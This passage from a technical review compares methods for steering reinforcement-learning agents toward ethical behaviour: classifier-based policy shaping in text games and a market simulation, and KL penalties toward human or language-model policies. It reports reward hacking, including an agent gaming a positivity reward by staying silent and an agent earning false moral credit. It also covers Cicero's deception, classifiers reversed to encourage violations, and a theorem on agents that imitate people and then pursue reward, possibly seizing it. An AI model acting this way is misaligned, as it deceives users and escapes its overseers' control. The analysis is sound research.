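Al Nahian and colleagues compared three ways of using the classifier. Two of them change the reward, multiplying it either by the approval score or by approval minus disapproval. The third, a form of policy shaping, multiplies each action's *logit* by approval minus disapproval. A logit is a number, positive or negative, that the agent's network gives an action, and the probability of the action is proportional to exp(logit).

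In Superhero World, the two agents with altered rewards almost always took the peaceful route, and the shaped agent took it more than half the time. In Clerk World, the agents with altered rewards hardly ever helped anyone. The shaped agent helped far more often but earned only about 40% of the best task score. Al Nahian and colleagues report that it showed two to six times as much normative behaviour as the alternatives. They conclude that policy shaping works better when helping conflicts with the task.

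Part of this result follows from the formulas. Helping a customer earns no task reward, and zero multiplied by any approval score is still zero, so the two agents with altered rewards received no reward for helping. Al Nahian and colleagues instead suggest that the reward for helping was too small to make up for the lost forms. Adding the approval score to the task reward would have provided a reward for helping. HAVA also multiplies the reward, but does so to withhold it after a breach, which multiplication can do.

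The formula for the shaped agent has a different flaw, which is that multiplying a negative logit by an approving score makes the approved action less likely. Suppose a clerk can help a customer or insult one, and the network gives both actions a logit of 1. The classifier scores helping at +2 and insulting at −2, so the new logits are 2 and −2, and the clerk helps 98% of the time. If both logits had been −1, the original policy would still have given each action a probability of 0.5, but the new logits would be −2 for helping and 2 for insulting, so the clerk would insult the customer 98% of the time.

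Adding the classifier's score to the logit would avoid this, and would amount to multiplying probabilities. The network may have learned to keep most of its logits positive, but Al Nahian and colleagues do not report whether it did. They do note that the shaped clerk's task score fell late in training without a matching rise in helpful actions, so helping does not account for all of the lost reward.

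The classifier was also unreliable in these worlds. On average, it rated annoying teammates and making fun of others as acceptable. It rated shooting the robbers slightly above urging them to surrender, and walking south as worse than beating the informant. The superhero's behaviour also depended on how the actions were worded. With two of the three sets of descriptions, it strongly preferred the peaceful actions, but with the third it mixed peaceful and violent ones.

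### The same formula in a simulated stock market

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, applied a similar method to *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to give other traders a false impression of demand. The detector learned to recognise spoofing from the order sequences of simulated traders, some of which Byrd had programmed to spoof, so it is not a model of moral judgement. An agent trained only on profit then discovered spoofing on its own.

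To discourage this, Byrd multiplied the Q-value of each action by 1 minus the detector's score. This works when the Q-value is positive, but when it is negative, the method has the same flaw as before. An action with a Q-value of −10 and a detector score of 0.9 rises to −1, so the suspicious action becomes more attractive. The agent's average detector score still fell from 0.755 to 0.043, and the agent kept about 35% of its profit.

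Byrd concludes that the agent stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but also says that the study equates spoofing with a high detector score. Other results leave room for doubt. The agent still earned about 50 times as much as one that could not spoof because it could not cancel orders. A group of high-frequency traders lost about $84,000 when the new agent was present, compared with $1,800 when the restricted agent was. The new agent may have found a legitimate strategy that required actions the restricted one lacked, or a kind of manipulation that the detector was not trained to recognize, and a low score cannot show which.

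### Jiminy Cricket and the fixed deduction

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues tested policy shaping in much larger worlds. They spent six months marking morally significant events in the source code of 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s, more than 400,000 lines in total. Each immoral act has a severity from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. An agent's immorality score is the total severity of the harm it does to others in an episode.

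The agents did not see these labels. A language model, GPT-2, proposed commands, and the agent learned Q-values for them. A second language model, fine-tuned on everyday moral judgements, rated each command for immorality. If the rating passed a threshold, the agent subtracted 10 from the action's Q-value:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10, if the classifier judges a immoral

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a), otherwise

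Under a Boltzmann policy, subtracting from an action's Q-value is the same as multiplying its probability by a small number and rescaling. At a temperature of 1, a deduction of 10 divides the odds of the action by about 22,000. The delivery robot's Q-value for pushing would fall from 7 to −3, against 6 for walking round. The deduction nearly bans pushing but leaves the relative probabilities of all other actions unchanged.

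| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of the game's points |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Task reward only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Fixed deduction, using the classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Deduction in proportion to the rating | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Penalty in the reward, using the classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Fixed deduction, using the game's own labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

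The fixed deduction reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points. Hendrycks and colleagues give the reduction as 64% in their text, but that is roughly how much higher the task agent's immorality score is than the shaped agent's. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, and two games account for about half of the total reduction.

The other rows help explain why the method worked. Deducting in proportion to the rating did worse on both measures, because an imperfect classifier then interfered with every action, including harmless ones. A penalty in the reward also reduced immorality less, because it comes after the act, while the deduction applies before it. The shaped agent was therefore less immoral at every stage of training. However, a penalty in the reward can account for an action's consequences, which the classifier could not predict.

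The classifier's only input was a sentence made of "I" and the command, such as "I take lamp", with no information about whose lamp it was. Even on short written scenarios, it was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard test. Using the games' own labels instead cut immorality to 0.13, so more accurate judgements would have helped a great deal.

### Whether low completion hides a task cost

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't sacrifice performance. But every agent earned less than 4% of the available points on average, so none of them got far enough to test this properly.

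In the experts' solutions, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. Hendrycks and colleagues say that these solutions contain few unnecessary immoral acts, but the experts' immorality score was still 14.12, so many of those acts were probably needed to finish the games. The ban would repeatedly block an agent capable of finishing them, and the agent would lose the points for each blocked action and any later points that depended on it. The weak agents seldom got that far, so much of their immoral behaviour served no purpose and they could avoid it without losing many points. The researchers did start some episodes up to 80% of the way through an expert's solution, so the agents saw later scenes, but they had only 100 actions to make progress.

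Because the agents make so little progress, small differences between runs also matter. In *Patronus*, Sagar retrained the task agent and the shaped agent on five of the games. The shaped agent earned 5.00% of the points and the task agent 6.55%, whereas in the original results for the same games the shaped agent led 6.9% to 6.2%. In the rerun, the shaped agent also did no less harm than the task agent per percentage point earned. Sagar trained for fewer steps and counted violations differently, so this is not an exact replication, but it weakens the claim that the deduction does not reduce task performance.

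### Blending after training

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* tests averaging on agents that had made more progress. It uses MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark Pan and colleagues built in 2023 from 134 text games in which the player chooses a character's actions. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes, labelled for deception, killing, stealing and other violations, as well as for seeking power and reducing other people's well-being. The researchers chose ten games with good coverage of these labels and trained one task agent on each.

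They then trained a separate classifier for each type of violation, using different games from the benchmark. Unlike the one in Jiminy Cricket, these classifiers see the text of the scene as well as the action. To steer an agent away from deception, the method turns the deception classifier's scores into probabilities that favour the least deceptive options, then averages these with the task policy:

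π(a) = (1 − α) × P_task(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

The task agent alone chooses the action when the blending weight α is 0, and the classifier alone chooses it when α is 1. The designer can change α at any time. The paper cites Griffith and colleagues for this formula, although they multiplied their policies instead.

The main comparison is with an agent that Pan and colleagues trained with a built-in conscience. The agent subtracts 1 or 2 from an action's Q-value whenever a classifier flags the action as immoral, harmful to well-being or power-seeking. This is a milder version of the Jiminy Cricket deduction.

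The table gives points as a percentage of those available and violations as a percentage of a random agent's. The third column shows how much of the task agent's lead in points over the random agent each agent keeps. At α = 0.5, for example, this is (15.6 − 11.98) / (29.67 − 11.98), or about 20%.

| Agent | Points | Share of lead over random play | Total violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 11.98 | 0% | 100 |
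| Task agent | 29.67 | 100% | 162.05 |
| Trained-in conscience | 27.65 | 89% | 105.70 |
| Blend, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 41% | 106.0 |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 20% | 100.1 |
| Blend, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 6% | 96.4 |
| Blend, α = 1 | 11.9 | 0% | 94.7 |

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* claims "superior alignment" over earlier methods, including the trained-in conscience. At α = 0.5, the blend scores 5.6 points lower than the conscience on total violations, but choosing actions at random also beats the conscience on this measure. The conscience is clearly better when game points are also counted, because it has about as many violations as the blend at α = 0.2 and keeps more than twice as much of the lead in game points over random play.

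The paper also claims that its method outperforms agents based on large language models. The best of these agents, which was instructed to behave morally, had 96.98 violations, fewer than the blend at α = 0.5, but it also earned fewer points. It used the smallest version of LLaMA 2, a 2023 model, and played little better than chance, so we can't draw conclusions about current models from this comparison.

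The blend does better when a designer cares about one type of violation. The total for each blend is an average over ten agents, each steered by one classifier away from one type. The average agent improved more on its own target than the totals suggest. At α = 0.5, the agent steered away from deception had a deception score of 78.9, compared with 98.4 for the trained-in conscience. For planning to harm others, the scores were 75.3 and 113.8. The conscience is meant to prevent every type at once, so a designer worried about one type may reasonably prefer the blend.

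### How much of the improvement comes from the classifier

Raising α from 0 to 0.2 has a surprisingly large effect. The classifier gets a fifth of the weight, but the agent loses more than half its lead over random play and nearly all of its excess violations.

An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests why. The researchers reversed the classifiers, so that each one steered the task agent towards a type of violation. At α = 0.2, these agents earned 19.3 points with 107.8 total violations, against 19.2 points and 106.0 violations for agents steered away from violations. Steering the task agent towards violations therefore reduced its total by about a third from 162.05, almost as much as steering it away from them, though the paper describes the result as a smaller increase in violations.

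Most of the improvement in the total therefore seems to come from diluting the task policy rather than from moral judgement. Few scenes involve any one type of violation. When none of the options involves killing, the killing classifier has little basis for ranking them, so its choices are almost random. At α = 0.2, it still makes about one choice in five. In a long story, those choices can lead the agent away from the route that earns points, where much of the task agent's wrongdoing occurs. A control that mixed in random choices at the same weight would show how much the classifiers add, but the paper does not include one.

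The direction of steering does matter for the targeted violation, especially at higher weights. At α = 0.8, killing scored 74 when the classifier discouraged it and 144 when the classifier encouraged it. For deception, the scores were 71 and 159.

The classifiers' errors add to the dilution. The researchers trained them to miss as few violations as possible, and they caught about 90% on average, but they also raised many false alarms. The published scores imply that only about one in nine of the actions flagged as killing involved killing, and about one in 75 of those flagged as unfair were unfair. The researchers argue that false alarms do little harm because they make the agent more cautious. But false alarms can still make the agent lose points, and when both options are harmless, a choice based on a false alarm is effectively random.

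Multiplying the probabilities would avoid much of this, since a classifier that rates all actions equally would leave the task policy unchanged. The trained-in conscience and the Jiminy Cricket deduction both work this way, and both kept most of the agent's task performance. However, the agent with the trained-in conscience also had the advantage of learning with the deductions in place, so it could plan around them. Applying a deduction to the trained MACHIAVELLI agents would be a simple way to separate the two effects, but nobody has done it.

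### Trading one violation for another

Steering an agent away from one violation can push it towards another. In one game from the benchmark, the agent stands over a wounded man. It can break his neck or take his water and supplies and leave him alive, so an agent steered away from killing would rob him.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* finds that killing, physical harm, stealing and the pursuit of power tend to rise and fall together across its ten games, so reducing one often reduces the others. Deception and spying tend to rise when killing and physical harm fall, probably because the games offer lying as an alternative to violence. Lying to avoid a killing is usually an improvement, but a total that counts each as one violation would show no change.

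Using several classifiers at once does not fully solve this, because the method averages them too. Suppose an agent has two options, and its policy gives killing a probability of 0.9. The killing classifier gives it 0.01, and nine other classifiers each give it 0.5. The average of all ten is 0.451, so at α = 0.5 the agent kills with probability 0.68. With the killing classifier alone, that probability would be 0.455. Each classifier the designer adds reduces the influence of the others. The researchers tested at most two at a time, with equal weights, and leave the choice of weights to future work.

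Sagar's own agent, the main subject of *Patronus*, adds up penalties instead. It uses moral foundations theory, which divides moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A language model sorted the Jiminy Cricket labels into these five categories, whose weights add up to 1. The agent takes the weighted total of an action's vices minus its virtues, multiplies it by 10, and subtracts the result from the action's Q-value. With equal weights, the Q-value falls by 2 if the action violates only care and by 10 if it violates all five categories.

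Sagar changed the weights to give agents the moral priorities that American liberals, moderates and conservatives had reported in surveys. The liberal agent did the least harm and the conservative agent the most, as expected from their weights for care, although the differences were small. Nearly two-thirds of the labels concerned harm and very few concerned loyalty or authority, so most of the weights applied to few labels.

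With equal weights, the agent earned 6.29% of the points, close to the task agent's 6.55%, and did about a third as much wrong for each percentage point. But it used the games' hidden labels, which the classifier-based agent could not see, so the two are not comparable. Sagar also checked 150 of the labels and found that about 19% were completely wrong. In one game, the language model had labelled warnings about dangerous places as acts of care, so an agent could earn moral credit by trying to walk into danger. The moderate agent did this more than the others. When that game was excluded, the agents' apparent virtue almost disappeared.

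### Reversing the steering

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* also used its reversed classifiers, without any retraining, on the agents with a trained-in conscience. At α = 0.8, killing rose from 102 to 163, about the level of the original task agent. Deception rose from 98 to 162, above the task agent's 142.

They present this as a benefit, because a designer may need to undo a choice of values that turns out to be wrong, or may want an agent to deceive where deception is appropriate. It is also a risk, because anyone who can adjust an agent's action probabilities can add a classifier and reverse its sign, and the conscience in these agents gave little protection against that. Al Nahian and colleagues similarly warn that someone could reverse the purpose of their own method by swapping the classifier's two scores.

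## Penalising distance from the human policy in the training objective

At the queue, policy shaping can multiply the human and task probabilities of each action. The same product also solves a training problem, in which the agent earns as much reward as it can while paying for every departure from the human policy. Writing π for the agent's policy and D for the KL divergence, training maximises

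J(π) = expected task reward − β × D(π ‖ human)

The blending weight β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of divergence from the human policy. Training with this penalty reduces the divergence directly, whereas ethics shaping turns it into rewards for particular actions.

### The best policy for a single decision

For one decision, with h(a) as the human probability of action a, the objective is

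J = Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/h(a)]

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise J. Every action must therefore have the same marginal value, μ:

Q(a) − β (ln[π(a)/h(a)] + 1) = μ

Solving for π(a), and choosing μ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π(a) = h(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ h(b) exp(Q(b)/β)

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on how reinforcement learning can reduce a model to a single strategy, sets out the derivation of the blended policy. This policy multiplies the human probability of each action by the exponential of reward over β, then rescales the results to sum to one. If people choose every action equally often, it is a Boltzmann policy with temperature β. The formula also holds for longer tasks with Q-values in place of rewards, provided the Q-values subtract the penalties that the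 agent will incur later.

When two actions earn the same reward, the exponentials cancel and the actions keep their original ratio (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*). If 52% of people pass a pillar on the left and both sides are equally quick, the robot also goes left 52% of the time.

### The queue at different weights

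Pushing earns 1 point more than walking round, and people push with probability 0.01, so the robot's odds of pushing are

(0.01/0.99) × exp(1/β)

At β = 1, exp(1/β) is 2.72 and the robot pushes with probability 2.7%. At β = 0.2, exp(1/β) is 148 and the probability is 60%. The two actions are equally likely when exp(1/β) equals 99, at β ≈ 0.218. The probability changes sharply around that point, and halving β to 0.109 raises it from 50% to 99%.

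A rare action becomes as likely as the usual one when it earns β ln(h_usual/h_rare) more reward, and each tenfold drop in how often people take it adds 2.3β to that amount. At β = 1, pushing needs an extra 4.6 points to become as likely as the usual action. If the queue grows and pushing saves five points, the robot goes back to pushing, 60% of the time. Letting a large reward outweigh the human policy can be useful. If the robot is carrying a defibrillator and earns 10 points more for pushing, it pushes 99.6% of the time, but only because someone included the emergency in the task reward.

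An action that people never take has a human probability of zero, so the product stays at zero however much reward the action earns. Smoothed frequencies and Wu and Lin's formula never give exactly zero, so both put a finite penalty on every action. However, Wu and Lin's formula would raise the penalty for pushing at β = 1 to about 2,886 points on the 1,000 queue recordings.

The penalty also applies to habits that have nothing to do with ethics. Suppose 90% of people in a corridor stop to browse, 10% head for the counter, and heading for the counter earns the robot 1 point more. The robot heads there 90% of the time only if β falls to about 0.228, and at that weight it pushes through the queue 45% of the time. A robot that always takes its most probable action can get both decisions right, but only with β between 0.218 and 0.455. Ethics shaping avoids this conflict by ignoring actions that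 are neither very rare nor nearly universal.

### Reversing the divergence

The designer could instead penalise D(human ‖ π), which puts the human policy first. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that putting the reference policy (here, the human policy) first penalises the agent for giving too little probability to actions the reference supports, whereas putting the agent's policy first discourages actions that are unlikely under the reference.

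*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the best policies under the two penalties. With the human policy first, the same reasoning as before leads to

π(a) = β h(a) / (μ − Q(a))

where μ must exceed the highest Q-value. The table gives the chance of pushing under each version.

| β | Agent first | Human first | Agent first, if people never push | Human first, if people never push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
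| 5 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 51% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

With the human policy first, the penalty weights each action by how often people take it, so pushing itself adds little. The penalty limits pushing only because pushing takes probability away from walking round. The robot never gives up walking round entirely, but it may do things that no person has ever done. A designer who wants to rule out rare harms should therefore put the agent's policy first.

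### Strength and resemblance in chess and Go

Most of the early evidence comes from games, where researchers wanted agents that played both well and like people. The piKL algorithm, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applies the penalty while the agent is choosing a move rather than during training.

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that explores likely continuations from the current position. Earlier work had shown that this search approximately maximises expected reward minus a penalty for distance from a starting policy. Their starting policy was cloned from human games. The chess policies, called Maia, each learned from about 10 million online games by players of similar strength. Raising the search setting c increases the penalty's weight and keeps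 the agent closer to the human policy.

The table shows how often the agent's preferred move matched the human player's, in percent, with a standard error of about 0.1.

| Players predicted | Cloned policy alone | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
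| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

With a moderate penalty weight, the agent predicted human moves better than the cloned policy did and was also much stronger. At some settings it won more than 90% of games against the cloned policy while still predicting human moves better. Strong players look ahead, which cloning captures poorly, so adding some search brought the agent closer to them. Search improved predictions of weaker players' moves less, and the best setting for them stayed closer to the cloned policy.

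### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory, move at the same time and need one another's support. These studies used the version without conversation. For each turn, piKL takes up to 30 likely actions per player from a cloned policy and simulates the turn over many rounds. In each round, every player draws an action using the product formula, with the average payoff so far in place of the Q-value. A player's final policy is the average of its policies over all rounds.

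At a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the cloned policy and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that policy. At 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% on score and about 6% on prediction. Scores run from 0 to 1. If people choose one action 99 times as often as another, the rarer action must score 0.46 more for the agent to choose both equally often at a weight of 0.1, and 0.0046 more at 0.001.

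Jacob and colleagues put the agent's policy first in Diplomacy, while their chess and Go search corresponds to the opposite order. They did not find the exact form critical, but they measured strength and resemblance to human play, which may not reveal whether a few rare actions have returned.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single weight with a range of weights. In each round of its algorithm, DiL-piKL, every simulated player draws a weight at random, so the agent prepares for opponents who follow human habits closely as well as opponents who mostly play to win. The researchers used DiL-piKL both to choose moves and in self-play training, where an agent plays against copies of itself.

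Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. The two versions averaged 27% and 26% of the score, compared with the 14.3% expected if all seven players were equally good. They ranked first and third on a rating that accounted for the strength of opponents. DORA, which had trained by self-play without human data, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd out of 43. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

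These results provide little evidence about how an agent would perform under a strong penalty. Diplodocus modelled other players as following human habits, but after the first turn the penalty on its own moves had a weight of only 0.0001. Another agent, trained with no penalty on its own play but against opponents that imitated people, averaged 23%. Each of these averages has a standard error of 4 points, so the tournament does not show whether that agent and Diplodocus differ in strength. Much of the benefit may have come from predicting people well rather than from acting like them.

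### Hanabi, and what games leave out

Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, so they rely on shared conventions for giving hints. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) cloned a policy from about 240,000 online games, then used search with a penalty for departing from that policy to build a model of players with different levels of skill. Two copies of the cloned policy averaged 19.72 points together, while two copies of the improved model averaged 21.81 with a penalty weight of 10, 22.06 with a weight of 5 and 22.66 with a weight of 1.

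They then trained a partner for this model by Q-learning, choosing the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ ln h(a)

This picks the most probable action under the product formula, with λ in place of β. λ was 0.1, low enough that the human policy mainly decided between actions of similar value. In the queue example, the same λ would deduct 0.46 from the value of pushing, too little to stop the agent from pushing. A final round of search during play corrected serious mistakes.

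The finished agent, trained with the penalty, averaged 17.18 points with 56 volunteers of mixed ability, while human experts averaged 14.54 with the same volunteers. An agent trained without the penalty averaged 16.73, too close to the penalised agent's score to distinguish the two. In a second test with expert partners, the penalised agent averaged 22.23 over 113 games and the unpenalised agent averaged 21.21 over 111, a difference that was suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.097).

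None of these game studies measured ethical violations, and in Diplomacy human-like play can include treachery. *AI Deception* (2023) documents that Cicero, a later Meta agent that negotiates with other players in writing, broke agreements and told outright lies. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) counted such behaviour by having people who played against Cicero mark messages as truthful or deceptive, and by using a program to look for broken commitments. Penalising an agent for departing from human Diplomacy play would not remove the kinds of deception that human players use.

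Results from the games show that staying close to the human policy need not reduce task performance, and can improve it when the agent's own estimates are unreliable or its partners are human. But the people in these recordings were trying to win the same game as the agent. Task performance would probably suffer more if the human policy were learned from people who had other goals.

### Driving with half an hour of human data

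Recent driving studies are more relevant to ethics because they count collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained simulated cars by self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years of driving. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A separate penalty for distance from the human policy, with a weight of 0.075, pulled the car towards a policy cloned from as little as 30 minutes of real driving.

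The cars were tested on 10,000 new scenes in which the surrounding traffic repeated recorded human movements. A collision counted as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it.

| Outcome | No penalty | Penalty, 30 minutes of data | Penalty, 3 hours of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
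| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Reached the destination with neither | 96.7% | 96.8% | 97.3% |

At-fault collisions fell by two-thirds, and the share of them with an impact above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. But cars trained with the penalty left the road about twice as often, so the success rate hardly changed. With only 10 minutes of data, at-fault collisions still fell, but total collisions rose to 3.9%.

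The penalised cars were also slower, averaging 64 steps per trip instead of 38. Because training discounted rewards by 1% per step, the delay reduced the value of reaching the destination by about 23%. Cornelisse and colleagues consider the slower pace more human, since drivers want to arrive on time rather than as early as possible.

The task reward already penalised collisions, so these figures do not show that human data can supply a norm the reward omits. There is better evidence in how the cars trained with the penalty for distance from the human policy drove. They kept longer distances, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions, none of which the reward covered. The researchers judged this from videos and did not count breaches.

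They also put the human policy first in the divergence, so the penalty would not have excluded manoeuvres that people never make. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) put the agent's policy first and used a much larger model of human driving. Their cars came closer to recorded human behaviour than cars trained on the task reward alone. The cars also crashed and left the road less often than two models trained to imitate people, which had collision rates of 6% and 17%.

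Chang and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, rewarding each action by the logarithm of its human probability. This is only part of the divergence and favours the single most typical action, while the full divergence also rewards variety. At the pillar, a robot rewarded this way would always go left because 52% of people do. When added to a reward for reaching the destination, the simpler reward left the cars about 21 metres from the recorded human paths, compared with 4 metres with the divergence.

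Closeness to human driving was a poor measure of safety in both studies. In Cornelisse and colleagues' comparison, an imitation model trained on 52 days of data drove most realistically but caused more collisions than the cars trained with the penalty. Chang and colleagues found that the standard realism score can favour agents that repeat collisions caused by sensor errors in the recordings.

### A model policy written by the designer

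*Affinity-based learning* keeps the penalty but replaces the human policy with probabilities that the designer chooses. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) proposes using it to teach virtues. Its example is from *Papers, Please*, a video game about an immigration officer who needs money for a family and can take bribes. A designer might specify honesty 95% of the time and loyalty 5%, with a weight λ that sets how strongly the penalty holds the agent to those probabilities.

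The basic version measures distance by the average squared difference between probabilities, not by KL divergence. This penalty is always finite, so it cannot rule out any action. If the designer set the human policy's probability of pushing to zero, the robot would still push with probability 1/(2λ), which is 10% at λ = 5.

*Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models* (2022) explains that the basic version also uses the same probabilities in every state. That suits a general preference, such as favouring right turns when driving a delivery van, but whether pushing forward is wrong depends on who is in front. Vishwanath and colleagues therefore suggest a second version that uses KL divergence and lets the probabilities vary with the state. The designer then has to set separate probabilities for each kind of situation.

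Ghasemi and Crowley describe a later test in a simplified game based on *Papers, Please*. As λ rose, the agent chose the virtuous action more often, approaching the frequency the designer had set, which is what the penalty is built to produce. The reported results do not include the trade-offs between virtues, and they were sensitive to both λ and the chosen probabilities.

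## The distance penalty when the human policy is a language model

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of mostly human writing. This is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The trained model gives a probability to each token a person might write next, so developers can use it as the human policy in a distance penalty. They usually fine-tune it on example answers before starting reinforcement learning. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, originally included a penalty for distance from a reference such as this fine-tuned model.

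A language model is only a rough guide to human conduct. It describes what people write, and people write about murder far more often than they commit it, but rarely record ordinary acts such as walking round a queue. Fine-tuning then moves the model away from ordinary writing and towards the answers its developers want. The fine-tuned model is not a dependable moral standard either. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small fine-tuned model, on harmful requests. It accepted none by default, but 76.1% when instructed to be malicious. A penalty that keeps an agent close to this model would tend to preserve both the default refusals and the compliance under malicious instructions.

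### Close to the imitation, far from people

An agent that stays close to an imitation of people need not stay close to the people themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Suppose that nobody ever drives into a worker in the loading bay, but the imitator was trained on few examples of loading bays and gives this a probability of 0.01. The divergence from people to the imitator is only about 0.01, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from people is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do.

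A reward-maximising agent can also raise that 1% if driving into the worker earns enough reward. The imitator's caution about unfamiliar places then makes the agent less safe, because the imitator leaves some probability on actions it cannot rule out, and the agent can exploit that probability.

### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove their main result for an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the recorded behaviour. A program of length L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so simpler explanations count for more, and programs lose weight when they predict badly. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No computer can carry out this method, called Solomonoff induction, exactly.

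For each program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event E happens and then pursues reward. Suppose the extra instructions take 20 bits. Both programs fit the recordings equally well before E happens, so the longer one keeps about a millionth of the shorter one's weight however much data the imitator is given. If the agent switches to pursuing reward when E happens, the switch adds at most 20 bits of KL divergence over the rest of its life. This is about 13.9 *nats*, the natural-logarithm units used in the earlier examples.

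The theorem applies when E happens for the first time. For any value v below the highest achievable, there is a policy π that is worth more than v and satisfies

D(π ‖ imitator) < K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

Here K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x, U is the reward function, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The bound includes K(vξ) because the search for a good policy needs the number vξ for its stopping condition. The printed theorem divides the sum by log 2, but the proof gives the bound above in bits. The divergence is the total over the agent's remaining life, under the worst-case observations.

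More data barely helps. It can make E more complicated to describe, because the simplest events may already have happened, but simple new events keep occurring. For example, the clock reaching step T is new when it happens. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could therefore imitate people and save its allowance until a simple new event occurs.

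The theorem implies danger only if we also assume that near-maximal reward requires something people would never accept, such as seizing control of the reward itself, and that the agent is capable enough to find such a policy. Real language models are also not ideal Bayesian predictors. In small experiments, *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry et al., 2025) found that transformers, the usual type of language model, settled on a single explanation less readily than Bayesian inference would, and could handle new combinations for which the Bayesian prediction was undefined. This weakens the link between the theorem and practice, but it does not show that real models would rule out dangerous actions any better.

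Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance can make things worse. With total variation distance, which depends on the difference between probabilities, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect. KL divergence at least keeps an action impossible if the imitator gives it zero probability.

### The teacher who stopped talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model used without further fine-tuning, played the student and also served as the human policy. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as a reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

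The researchers first tried the usual penalty with a fixed weight. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a weight large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They replaced this fixed-weight penalty with a fixed allowance of 10 or 20 nats of distance from the human policy over the whole conversation. An agent uses 10 nats if it always does something that the human policy does once in 22,000 conversations, and 20 nats if the human policy does it about once in 485 million.

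With a limit of 20 nats on its distance from the original model, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and empty replies are so short that many fit into one conversation. The first few silences used up much of the limit, but after them silence was the likely continuation, so staying silent added almost nothing to the distance. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases and above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

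Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you", though they did not measure this in the training data. If they are right, the 10-nat agent diverged more from human behaviour than from the language model's imitation of it, as expected from the argument. When they doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same total divergence allowance, silences were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A low divergence per token therefore gives little reassurance in a long task.

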